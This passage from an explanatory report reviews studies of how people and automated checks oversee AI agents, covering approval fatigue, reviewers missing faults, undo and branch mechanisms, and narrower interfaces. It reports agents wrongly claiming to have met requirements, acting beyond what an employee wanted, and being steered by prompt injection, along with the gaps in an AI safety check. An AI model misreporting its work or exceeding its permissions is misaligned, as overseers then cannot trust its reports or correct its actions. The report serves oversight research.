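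| Citation | A short explanation linked to screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | The task's requirements and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the difference may be due to task difficulty. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which may explain why the flowchart did badly. An agent can search the right websites in a sensible order and still copy down the wrong price.

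For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record, so that clicking on a requirement opened the relevant step and screenshot. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new display and 35 of 48 with the old. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, though with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

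The new display raised accuracy slightly but apparently did not help participants catch more errors. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people using the old display had rejected. When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than with the old one (3.6).

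The new display may have increased their confidence because it repeated some of the agent's mistakes. The researchers prepared the display's checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own record. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the checklist showed a green tick. A plain-language summary of a database change could mislead a manager in the same way if it were based on the agent's account instead of the database.

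### Watching an agent on the screen

The people in the Magentic-UI studies mostly reviewed work after the agent had finished. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people watching an agent use a screen. They built imitation shopping, social media and video websites, each with one manipulative design, or "dark pattern". One site, for example, preselected a setting that assumed the user's consent.

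Twenty-two people each did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight by watching a recording of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent. They could skip a task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing, and letting the recording continue counted as approval.

Compared with people doing the tasks themselves, supervisors avoided ten of the 16 designs more often, four equally often and two less often. (The researchers report 14 improvements in their summary, but their published rates show that four of these were ties.) Supervisors did better overall partly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, so they could avoid a manipulation without recognising it.

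Supervisors noticed less manipulation than people working alone, reporting nothing manipulative in 66% of cases compared with 59%. Several admitted that they had looked only at what the agent selected. One said of the other products on the page, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

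Tang and colleagues had also tested Operator without a supervisor. It avoided 11 of the 16 designs by itself and stopped to ask the user on the other five. Those five were also where supervisors did worst:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting already selected | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% |
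| Important information hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On the other 11 designs, supervisors succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each rate comes from about a dozen people or fewer, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the agent tended to ask for help with decisions that people also found hard. It was probably still right to ask, since the user's data was involved, but asking didn't ensure a good decision.

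The experiment shows that people can have the whole page in front of them and still miss the part that matters. Nobody reviewed an API log, so the experiment is not evidence that a screen is worse than a log.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Experiments last about an hour, but people at work may answer approval prompts all day, which can lead to approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

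Even careful reviewers can have a high approval rate. If one command in 200 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of commands. Anthropic accepts that most of the commands are probably safe. It points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a command does, and a developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have spotted a danger.

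Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

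The company ran the test to support a product. In auto mode, a separate AI check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. The check stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped six that the check would have allowed.

The human figure may be lower than it would be at work. The testers used an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have assumed nothing could go wrong. Some of the Python programmers similarly said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But low stakes wouldn't obviously explain why detection fell as the prompts accumulated. The decline fits approval fatigue, though it could also have occurred because the people who reached 50 prompts differed from the others.

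The experiment also tested only clearly dangerous commands. In an earlier evaluation, the AI check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the employee. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

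The check could lack context, much as a person does. The version Anthropic first described received the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the output of those commands. If an agent tried to cancel "job abc123", the check couldn't determine whether the agent had looked up that identifier or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation because hidden instructions in the output might otherwise have manipulated the check.

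### From approving to interrupting

Many users had stopped approving individual actions before auto mode became the default in August 2026. By June, 49.5% of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that people still received.

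Experienced users give the agent more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and typically lasts about 45 seconds.)

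Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That may be right, but an interruption doesn't show that someone was watching for harm, since in 17% of cases people interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The records also can't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. People who have completed 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, since those who distrusted it had less reason to continue.

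Independent records differ on whether Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, while Claude Code asked in about 3%. The results may differ because the two groups of users were different. Either way, a company would be taking a risk if it relied on the agent to recognise when it needs help.

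Users in *SWE-chat* most often objected after the agent had finished a turn, by telling it what to correct. This suits programming, where a developer can usually change the code again before anyone uses it, but the correction would come too late if the agent had just paid an invoice.

Most of these figures concern programmers, but Anthropic also studied a broader set of nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. It estimated that 73% of the actions had some human involvement and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions from limited information, and Anthropic couldn't always distinguish a real action from a test. Human involvement also doesn't necessarily mean that someone examined the action. At a rate of 0.8%, a million actions would include about 8,000 irreversible ones.

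### What people say about their own oversight

The Python programmers were about as confident after missing a fault as after fixing one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful than their confidence, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Of the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they fixed. Asking employees whether they checked a change more carefully than usual may therefore be more useful than asking whether they are careful.

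Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users before the experiment. Some said they knew when they were approving things without thinking, and did so deliberately when little depended on the result. Others realised only after something went wrong. One became more careful after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Users may also be mistaken about what their software asks them to approve. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When Claude's permission setting was "Needs approval", the software sometimes let an AI reviewer approve an action, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. A person with that setting could sincerely but wrongly report in a survey that they approved every action.

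Surveys of organisations have the same problem, because respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey could report only the security incidents they knew about. Questions about whether a company can trace its agents' actions are even harder to answer. Before Microsoft fixed the missing entries in its Copilot logs, an administrator who knew that logging was on could have wrongly concluded that every file access was traceable. Researchers would learn more by asking when the company last traced an action to the person who requested it, and how long that took.

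Some companies may have little to base an answer on. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that 12 gave users no way to monitor their usage, or only notified them once they reached a limit. This finding covers the products' features rather than how customers use them, and a company can keep its own logs.

A company can also test its reviewers instead of asking them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. Like Mitchell and colleagues, it also recommends planting incorrect proposals, which the software would block before they took effect. The planted proposals are the most useful part, because a quick approval or a low rejection rate could mean that the agent's work is good. If reviewers miss most of them, the agent has less supervision in practice than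 the company's policy describes.

### When the overseer sees neither code nor screen

The people in these experiments could usually inspect more than someone who oversees a database or cloud agent through an approval prompt.

| Study | What people could inspect | What they could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | The requirements, the code and the results of their own tests | Nothing outside the study |
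| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | The agent's record, screenshots and the live website | Nothing outside the study |
| Tang and colleagues | The agent's plan and a recording of its screen | Nothing, because the personal data was fictional |
| Anthropic's testers | The text of the command | Nothing outside the test environment |
| A manager with a raw API prompt | An identifier and a new value | The company's data |

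The manager could be worse off mainly because evidence is harder to get. In the example of the script that changed a security setting on 40 websites, the console would have shown each site's name and current setting, the kind of evidence that most of the Python programmers who missed a fault never produced. But the manager would still have had to recognise the three staff login pages, which might be difficult after 30 similar screens.

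Lack of skill could make this worse. The less experienced Python programmers found fewer faults but were no less confident. A manager who can't read a script might similarly approve it because the agent's explanation sounds sensible.

In other ways, the manager might do better than the participants. A sales manager knows the customers and might recognise that one of them shouldn't have a $50,000 credit limit, whereas the Python programmers had to judge an unfamiliar function against a list of requirements. Real consequences may also make people more careful, and a request to change one address takes less time to read than a page of code. These advantages depend on the prompt containing the customer's name and the old value.

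*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests the effect of the prompt more directly. Eighty volunteers acted as reviewers for an agent, with 20 using each of four displays. Each person approved or refused 12 actions.

| Display | Inputs to the action | Company rules | Earlier actions | Combined consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | No | No | No | No |
| Action-grounded | Yes | No | No | No |
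| Chronological log | Yes | Yes | In time order | No |
| Consequence-based | Yes | Yes | Linked to the request | Yes |

The last two displays contain the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of how the software organises those facts. This matters in cases like the agent with permission to both read salary records and send email. If it asked to send a message, the conventional display wouldn't show that it had just opened the salary file. The log would show this if the reviewer found the right line, and the consequence-based display would connect the two actions.

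This experiment varies what reviewers see, but neither it nor the other studies showed the same change to some reviewers as the agent's raw API call and to others as a form on a screen. The studies therefore can't separate the mistakes people miss because the agent uses a more powerful interface from those they miss because they are tired, inexperienced or checking the wrong thing. A direct test could give finance staff the same credit limit changes, some of them wrong, either as API calls or on the customer page they normally use, and count the errors each group caught.

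## Trials of remedies: undo, staged changes and shared views

Reviewers miss many errors even when they make an effort, so researchers and vendors have also looked for ways to reverse agents' mistakes or make changes easier to see before they take effect. GoEX (2024), a design for software that carries out agents' actions, proposed early on that a person can check an action after it happens if they can undo it or limit the damage. Researchers have since tested several forms of undo, database copies for agents to work in, and interfaces meant for both agents and people. Most of these trials measured whether the software worked, not whether it helped people supervise agents.

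### What a snapshot restores

The simplest form of undo is to restore a snapshot, a copy of the data taken before the agent's change. This also erases any changes other people have made since.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with text files. They simulated an agent's edit, in some cases followed by someone else's, and tried three ways of undoing the first one:

| Method | No later edit | Later edit in another paragraph | Later edit to the same line |
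|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole old file | Works | Destroys the later edit | Destroys the later edit |
| Restore only if nothing has changed since | Works | Refuses | Refuses |
| Merge the versions | Works | Removes only the agent's edit | Refuses |

The results were the same for all four versions of the file. Similarly, after a tool created a table in a database and someone added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but destroyed the new row. A test that only compared the database with its earlier state would have counted this as a success.

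A more careful undo reverses only the agent's own change. Suppose an agent wrongly raises a customer's credit limit from $5,000 to $50,000. This SQL command restores the old limit, but only if the current one is still the agent's:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET credit_limit = 5000
WHERE id = 4182 AND credit_limit = 50000;
```

If a colleague has since set the limit to $20,000, the command changes nothing, and someone has to decide which figure is right. Such conditional commands worked as intended in all of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, but the tests were small and never had two programs writing at the same time. The method also requires a record of the old value, which many systems don't keep.

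### Refunds and other compensating actions

A snapshot covers only the data inside one system. If an agent charges the wrong customer $200, restoring the company's database would erase its record of the charge without returning the money. The company needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund. Both the charge and the refund will appear on the customer's statement. If the agent also emailed a receipt, the company can't unsend it and can only send a correction.

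*SagaLLM* (2025) applies an older database technique, the saga, to agents. The software splits a long job into steps and pairs each one with a compensating action to reverse it. If a step fails, the software can reverse the completed steps, starting with the latest, using the inputs and outputs it saved. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) also reverses the latest step first, but it works from a log so that recovery doesn't depend on the model's reasoning.

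These systems plan the recovery after a failure has happened. *POLAR* (2026) instead works out the recovery steps before the agent acts, so that a person can inspect them before approving. An approval prompt could then show that a refund would reverse the $200 charge and warn that no recovery step exists for the email. Even a manager who couldn't read the underlying API call would know which of the two requests deserves more attention.

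*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation works only if the compensating action exists and succeeds. An agent may also not know whether there is anything to compensate. If the payment company charges the customer but its reply gets lost, an agent that tries again will charge the customer twice. It should first check with the payment company whether the charge went through.

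### A trial with deliberate faults

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, measured how well recovery works when tools fail in the middle of a task. Their software treats actions differently depending on whether it can reverse or postpone them:

- It carries out reversible actions, such as a hotel booking, immediately and cancels them if the plan fails, sometimes for a fee.
- It postpones some other actions, such as saving a local file, until the plan is complete.
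- It also holds back irreversible actions, such as an email, until then.

The researchers gave an agent 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. At that rate, a task with ten calls has a 97% chance of at least one fault. They counted a task as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or half-finished changes.

| Recovery method | Clean successes |
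|---|---|
| Atomix | 17 of 30 (57%) |
| Return to a saved checkpoint and replay | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| The other methods, including ordinary compensation | 0% to 7% |

The difference between the first two methods could easily be due to chance. In a separate test, Atomix held back all 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out and released all 500 that should. It added only microseconds to each action. The larger burden is on developers, who have to write an adapter for every tool and label its actions correctly. If a developer labelled an email as reversible, Atomix would send it immediately.

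The faults were technical, such as timeouts and lost replies, which can trigger the software to undo changes. If an agent successfully changes the wrong customer's address, there is no failed call to trigger an undo. Developers can add a check that runs before Atomix makes a plan's changes final, but Mohammadi and colleagues don't supply one that compares the changes with what the user wanted. Their results are therefore good evidence about interrupted work but provide little evidence about mistaken decisions.

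### What happened when people needed to recover

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with long-term memory, 27 of 435 works covered rollback and none measured how often recovery succeeded.

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, looked for public reports of people using recovery features in real work. The search covered 38 coding agents and platforms for running agents, and included at most one report per product for each type of feature. Of the 128 reports, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, while the other ten were unclear.

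| Feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs that help someone repair the damage | 25 | 7 |

Some features lost data even though they worked as designed. When a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved changes, much as in the file tests. In Kilo Code, another coding agent, an undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents.

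Most of the reports came only from pages where users report faults, so these figures aren't failure rates. Language models did the initial classification, and Hapuarachchi checked it. The study is more reliable about which features exist. None of the 38 products offered compensating actions for changes an agent had made in outside systems, and nobody had reported using any of the 12 research systems in real work, with one possible exception. Hapuarachchi helped to develop one of those research systems, so the finding about their use isn't self-serving.

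### How long an undo window should be

A soft delete helps only if someone notices the mistake before the waiting period ends. As an illustration, assume that the time to notice an error follows an exponential distribution. Under this assumption, the chance that someone notices in the next hour is the same however long the error has already gone unnoticed. The share of errors that people notice too late is then:

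```text
share missed = e^(−window ÷ average time to notice)
```

If people take 24 hours on average to notice an error, a 48-hour window misses e⁻², or about 13.5%, of errors. If they take an average of 60 days, it misses about 97%.

| Undo window | Missed, average of 24 hours | Missed, average of 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 13.5% | 97% |
| 7 days | 0.1% | 89% |
| 30 days | Almost none | 61% |
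| 180 days | Almost none | 5% |

To catch 95% of errors, the undo window has to be about three times the average time people take to notice one. If half of a company's errors are deletions that take an average of one day to notice, and half are wrong values that take 60, a 48-hour window misses about 55% of all errors.

Real detection times are unlikely to follow this curve exactly, because some errors stop a business within minutes and others are never noticed. PocketOS noticed its missing database almost immediately, but Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its security-test incidents. The calculation still shows why 48 hours can be more than enough for a deleted database and almost useless for a wrong credit limit.

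A longer window requires the company to store more old data, including data it might want to destroy. The longer an error lasts, the more legitimate work people build on it, so a full restore after two months could do more harm than the original mistake. For wrong values, a permanent history of each field would be more useful than a longer window.

### Working on a branch

An agent can also prepare its changes where they don't affect live data. A database branch is a separate version of a database that the agent can edit freely. At first the branch shares all its stored data with the original, and the database copies only the parts that the agent changes. When the agent has finished, a person can compare the branch with the live data and decide whether to merge it.

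The invented company with 40 websites shows what a reviewer could gain. The agent's script gave no sign that it would weaken security on three staff login pages. If the agent had made the same changes on a copy of the settings, the software could have shown this summary:

| Old setting | New setting | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Low | 37 shops |
| High | Low | 3 staff login pages |

The manager could spot the problem in the second row without reading any code. The summary would also come from the data rather than from the agent's account.

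*BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) examined four commercial databases with branches and found that only Dolt fully supported comparing two branches. Neon, one of the two systems that performed best overall, offered neither comparison nor merging, so a company using it would have to build its own way to show the difference.

They also tested the systems, along with two methods built into PostgreSQL, on five simulated agent jobs, each limited to two hours. No system finished all five. Neon allowed only 20 active branches at once and completed 25 of 100 steps in a software development job. Dolt finished that job and two others, but its reads were between 5 and 4,000 times slower than Neon's as branches and changes accumulated. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating a branch.

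These limits matter less for supervision than they may seem to, because the hardest job created 1,000 branches so that an agent could explore possible futures. A company that wants one branch for each proposed change would need far fewer. But *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025) reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches and performed 50 times as many rollbacks as people did. It's unclear how many of those rollbacks corrected mistakes and how many ended experiments.

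Performance is less of a problem in some systems for analysing data. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the data company Bauplan runs for its customers. It creates hundreds of thousands of branches a week, 95% of them in about 80 milliseconds or less. Only about ten in every 100,000 attempted merges conflict with someone else's change. *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, 2025) describes an earlier prototype in which agents repair faulty data processing on such branches, with automatic checks on the result.

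GitLake's developers recommend that people approve each merge into live data, but the software doesn't require it. Their sample code merges as soon as an automatic check passes. They also found a flaw in the design by using a formal model. If a failed run leaves an unfinished branch behind, another agent can start from that branch and later merge the incomplete data.

### When the difference is too long

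A branch postpones the reviewer's work until the end of the task but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent corrects 8,000 customer addresses on a branch. At five seconds per change, reading the whole list would take about 11 hours, and a reviewer would probably stop reading closely long before the end. Sheng and colleagues expect verification to become the bottleneck soon, because agents can explore options faster than people can check them.

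Grouping similar changes, as in the website example, shortens the list when the agent does the same thing many times. It works less well for 8,000 different addresses. The software could instead show the unusual changes, such as customers whose country changed, and a random sample of the rest. If 1% of the changes were wrong, a sample of 100 would contain at least one error about 63% of the time. A sample that size would often catch a batch with many errors, but would probably miss a single wrong address among 8,000.

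A branch also can't prevent effects outside the database. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Data Environments*, describe a single web request that starts background jobs, calls other companies' services, writes files and changes a database. If an agent tests a new order on a branch and the application emails the customer, the company can discard the order but can't unsend the email. Test versions of applications therefore usually need their connections to email and other outside services switched off.

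### Affora: one interface for agents and people

Branches help people review data, but many employees supervise agents through ordinary business software. Affora, which an independent researcher released in September 2026, is a set of components and rules for building web pages that both agents and people can use. It addresses a common problem in which a control is obvious on the screen but missing or unclear in the description of the page that an agent receives. A menu might list its choices only after someone clicks it, or a message confirming a change might vanish after a few seconds. Affora keeps such information in the page permanently and lets designers choose the page's colours and layout.

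Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, first compared 60 kinds of component in different versions. Agents succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML, the basic language of web pages, and between 68% and 87% with eight popular component libraries. Gao then tested Affora on specially built pages and on existing applications:

| Test | Before | With Affora |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's own pages, main set | 46 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
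| Gao's own pages, harder set | 28 of 33 | 33 of 33 |
| shadcn-admin, items behind unhelpful labels | 16 of 71 | 46 of 72 |
| shadcn-admin, items already visible | 82 of 88 | 81 of 90 |
| MUI dashboard | 95 of 120 | 97 of 120 |
| Atomic CRM, a customer database | 71 of 98 | 70 of 99 |

Affora helped agents a lot on pages with the faults it was designed to fix, but hardly at all on others. In a test shop, agents succeeded in 9 of 117 attempts both with and without the published rules. After Gao added a rule for the shop's particular fault, they succeeded 80 times. The agents ran on small and medium-sized models, so a stronger model might have coped with more of the original pages.

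A text file of instructions for the agent did almost as well on Gao's own pages, with 60 of 60 and 32 of 33. For a company that only wants its agent to succeed, such a file would be cheaper than rebuilding the pages. Affora might still make supervision easier, because a supervisor could see the same choices, progress and results as the agent. Gao describes this as an implication of the design, but tested only machine readers and didn't measure it. Nobody has yet shown that a person catches more of an agent's errors on an Affora page.

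The study also found that confirmation steps added work for the agents. It didn't measure how many mistakes those steps might prevent, so the finding isn't a reason to remove them.

Gao's most useful suggestion for this problem is that an agent could work through an API while the software shows the important results on a page people can read. The page would list what had changed, what was unfinished, what had failed and what someone could still reverse. The agent would keep the speed of an API, and the supervisor would not have to depend on the API's log.

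### WebMCP: tools inside the page

*WebMCP* (Walderman, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by engineers at Microsoft and Google, describes another way to share an interface. Web pages would offer tools directly to an agent in the user's browser. The agent wouldn't have to work out which button to press, and the user could watch the page change. In the proposal's example, a woman asks an agent to edit a yard sale flyer. The design website shows the edits as a batch of "uncommitted" changes, which she can review or undo. When she orders printed copies, the agent fills in the order and leaves her to press the checkout button.

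This helps only if someone is looking at the page. The proposal explicitly excludes agents that work without human oversight, and it isn't meant to replace MCP servers that connect to a company's systems directly. It would do little for an agent that updates supplier records overnight.

Whether users can see what a WebMCP tool does depends on how the website builds it. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's site for web developers, says that the tools run visibly on the page, but each tool is a function that the website's developer writes, and it could change something that the page doesn't show. The developer also decides whether to label a tool as read-only and whether to ask the user for confirmation.

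WebMCP is still experimental. Websites can try it from Chrome 149, and Google's trial notice, *Intent to Experiment*, estimates a full release in Chrome 157. The April 2026 version of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, *WebMCP*, had an empty security section and only a placeholder where the steps for asking the user should have been. Reviews by the architecture, privacy and security groups of W3C, the web standards body, were still unfinished in August, according to W3C's minutes of a meeting that month, *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026). None of these documents tests whether people supervise an agent better with WebMCP.

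### The same safeguard on every route

Some gaps between interfaces can be closed more simply by building the safeguard into the system behind both. Railway did this when it extended its dashboard's 48-hour deletion delay to deletions made through its API.

Roboflow, whose customers train image-recognition models, made a similar change in May 2026. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* (2026) explains that deleted items now stay in a trash folder for 30 days. Customers can delete and restore items through the dashboard, the API, a Python library or the command line. An employee can therefore use the dashboard to restore what an agent deleted through the API. Separate permissions control who can delete items and who can restore them.

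The safeguard has two limits. A user can empty the trash immediately instead of waiting 30 days, so a customer should check whether an agent's credential allows this. Deleting a project also cancels any model training in progress, and restoring the project wouldn't recover the time lost.

Roboflow's announcement gives no figures on how often customers restore anything. But a shared trash folder is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on which route an agent chooses. By the earlier calculation, 30 days would be ample for a deleted project that someone uses every day, but much less reliable for one that people open twice a year.

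### What a narrower interface costs

A company could avoid many of these problems by giving agents less power than people have. The strictest version is read-only access, which prevents an agent from damaging data but also from doing most office work.

Making agents use the screen instead of an API is a milder restriction. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) found that with access to MCP tools, most models completed computer tasks more accurately and in fewer steps. In the 2026 comparison of screen and API use, agents did about as well with either. The two studies used different tasks and models, but they suggest that newer agents lose less accuracy without an API. They may still be slower, though that also gives a supervisor more time to react.

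Another option is to remove or restrict the actions that nobody can reverse. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers by how well someone could recover from their use:

| Class | Tools |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 333 |
| Someone can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| Someone can compensate at a known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | 39 |
| Irreversible | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change something fall into the last class, so blocking them all would remove much of what makes an agent useful. The labels are drafts made with AI help. When one author reviewed 148 of them, also with AI suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the drafts, and most of the others were more severe. Counting tools doesn't show how often agents use them. Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible suggests companies could restrict such actions without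 interrupting most work.

Requiring approval is less drastic than blocking, but it also has a drawback. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recordings of agents at work and counted the times each rule would have required a person's approval. Some of the recordings contained successful prompt injections.

| When the software asks | Harmless successful tasks with no prompt | Harmful actions that trigger a prompt |
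|---|---|---|
| Only for severe actions | 312 of 770 | 9 of 29 |
| For every action that changes something | 118 of 770 | 18 of 29 |
| Based on reversibility and what the agent has read | 119 of 770 | 29 of 29 |

The third rule would have triggered a prompt for every harmful action in this small group, but it would also have interrupted about 85% of the harmless tasks. It did better than the second only because it treated web browsing as a way for data to leak. All the recordings came from one older model, and a prompt prevents harm only if the person refuses.

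Better undo features might reduce the number of prompts, because a company could let an agent make reliably reversible changes without asking. In the recordings, however, saving a copy before certain file edits removed only one of 1,904 prompts in harmless tasks, because few of the actions met the conditions for a safe restore.

Whether a restriction is worthwhile depends partly on what an accident would cost. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks a month, each worth $5 to the company, and a narrower interface would prevent 200 of them, at a cost of $1,000 a month. If the restriction also prevents a $100,000 accident, it pays for itself when the chance of that accident would otherwise be above 1% a month. Ang and colleagues argue that companies give the worst case even more weight than this calculation does, because a single serious failure can put people off automation altogether. Limiting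 the possible damage could make companies willing to use agents for more tasks.

A company can keep much of the benefit by restricting only the last step of a task. An agent that handles complaints could read the customer's history, work out the refund and write the email, then leave the refund and the email for an employee to send. The employee still has to check those two items, but nothing has left the company yet.
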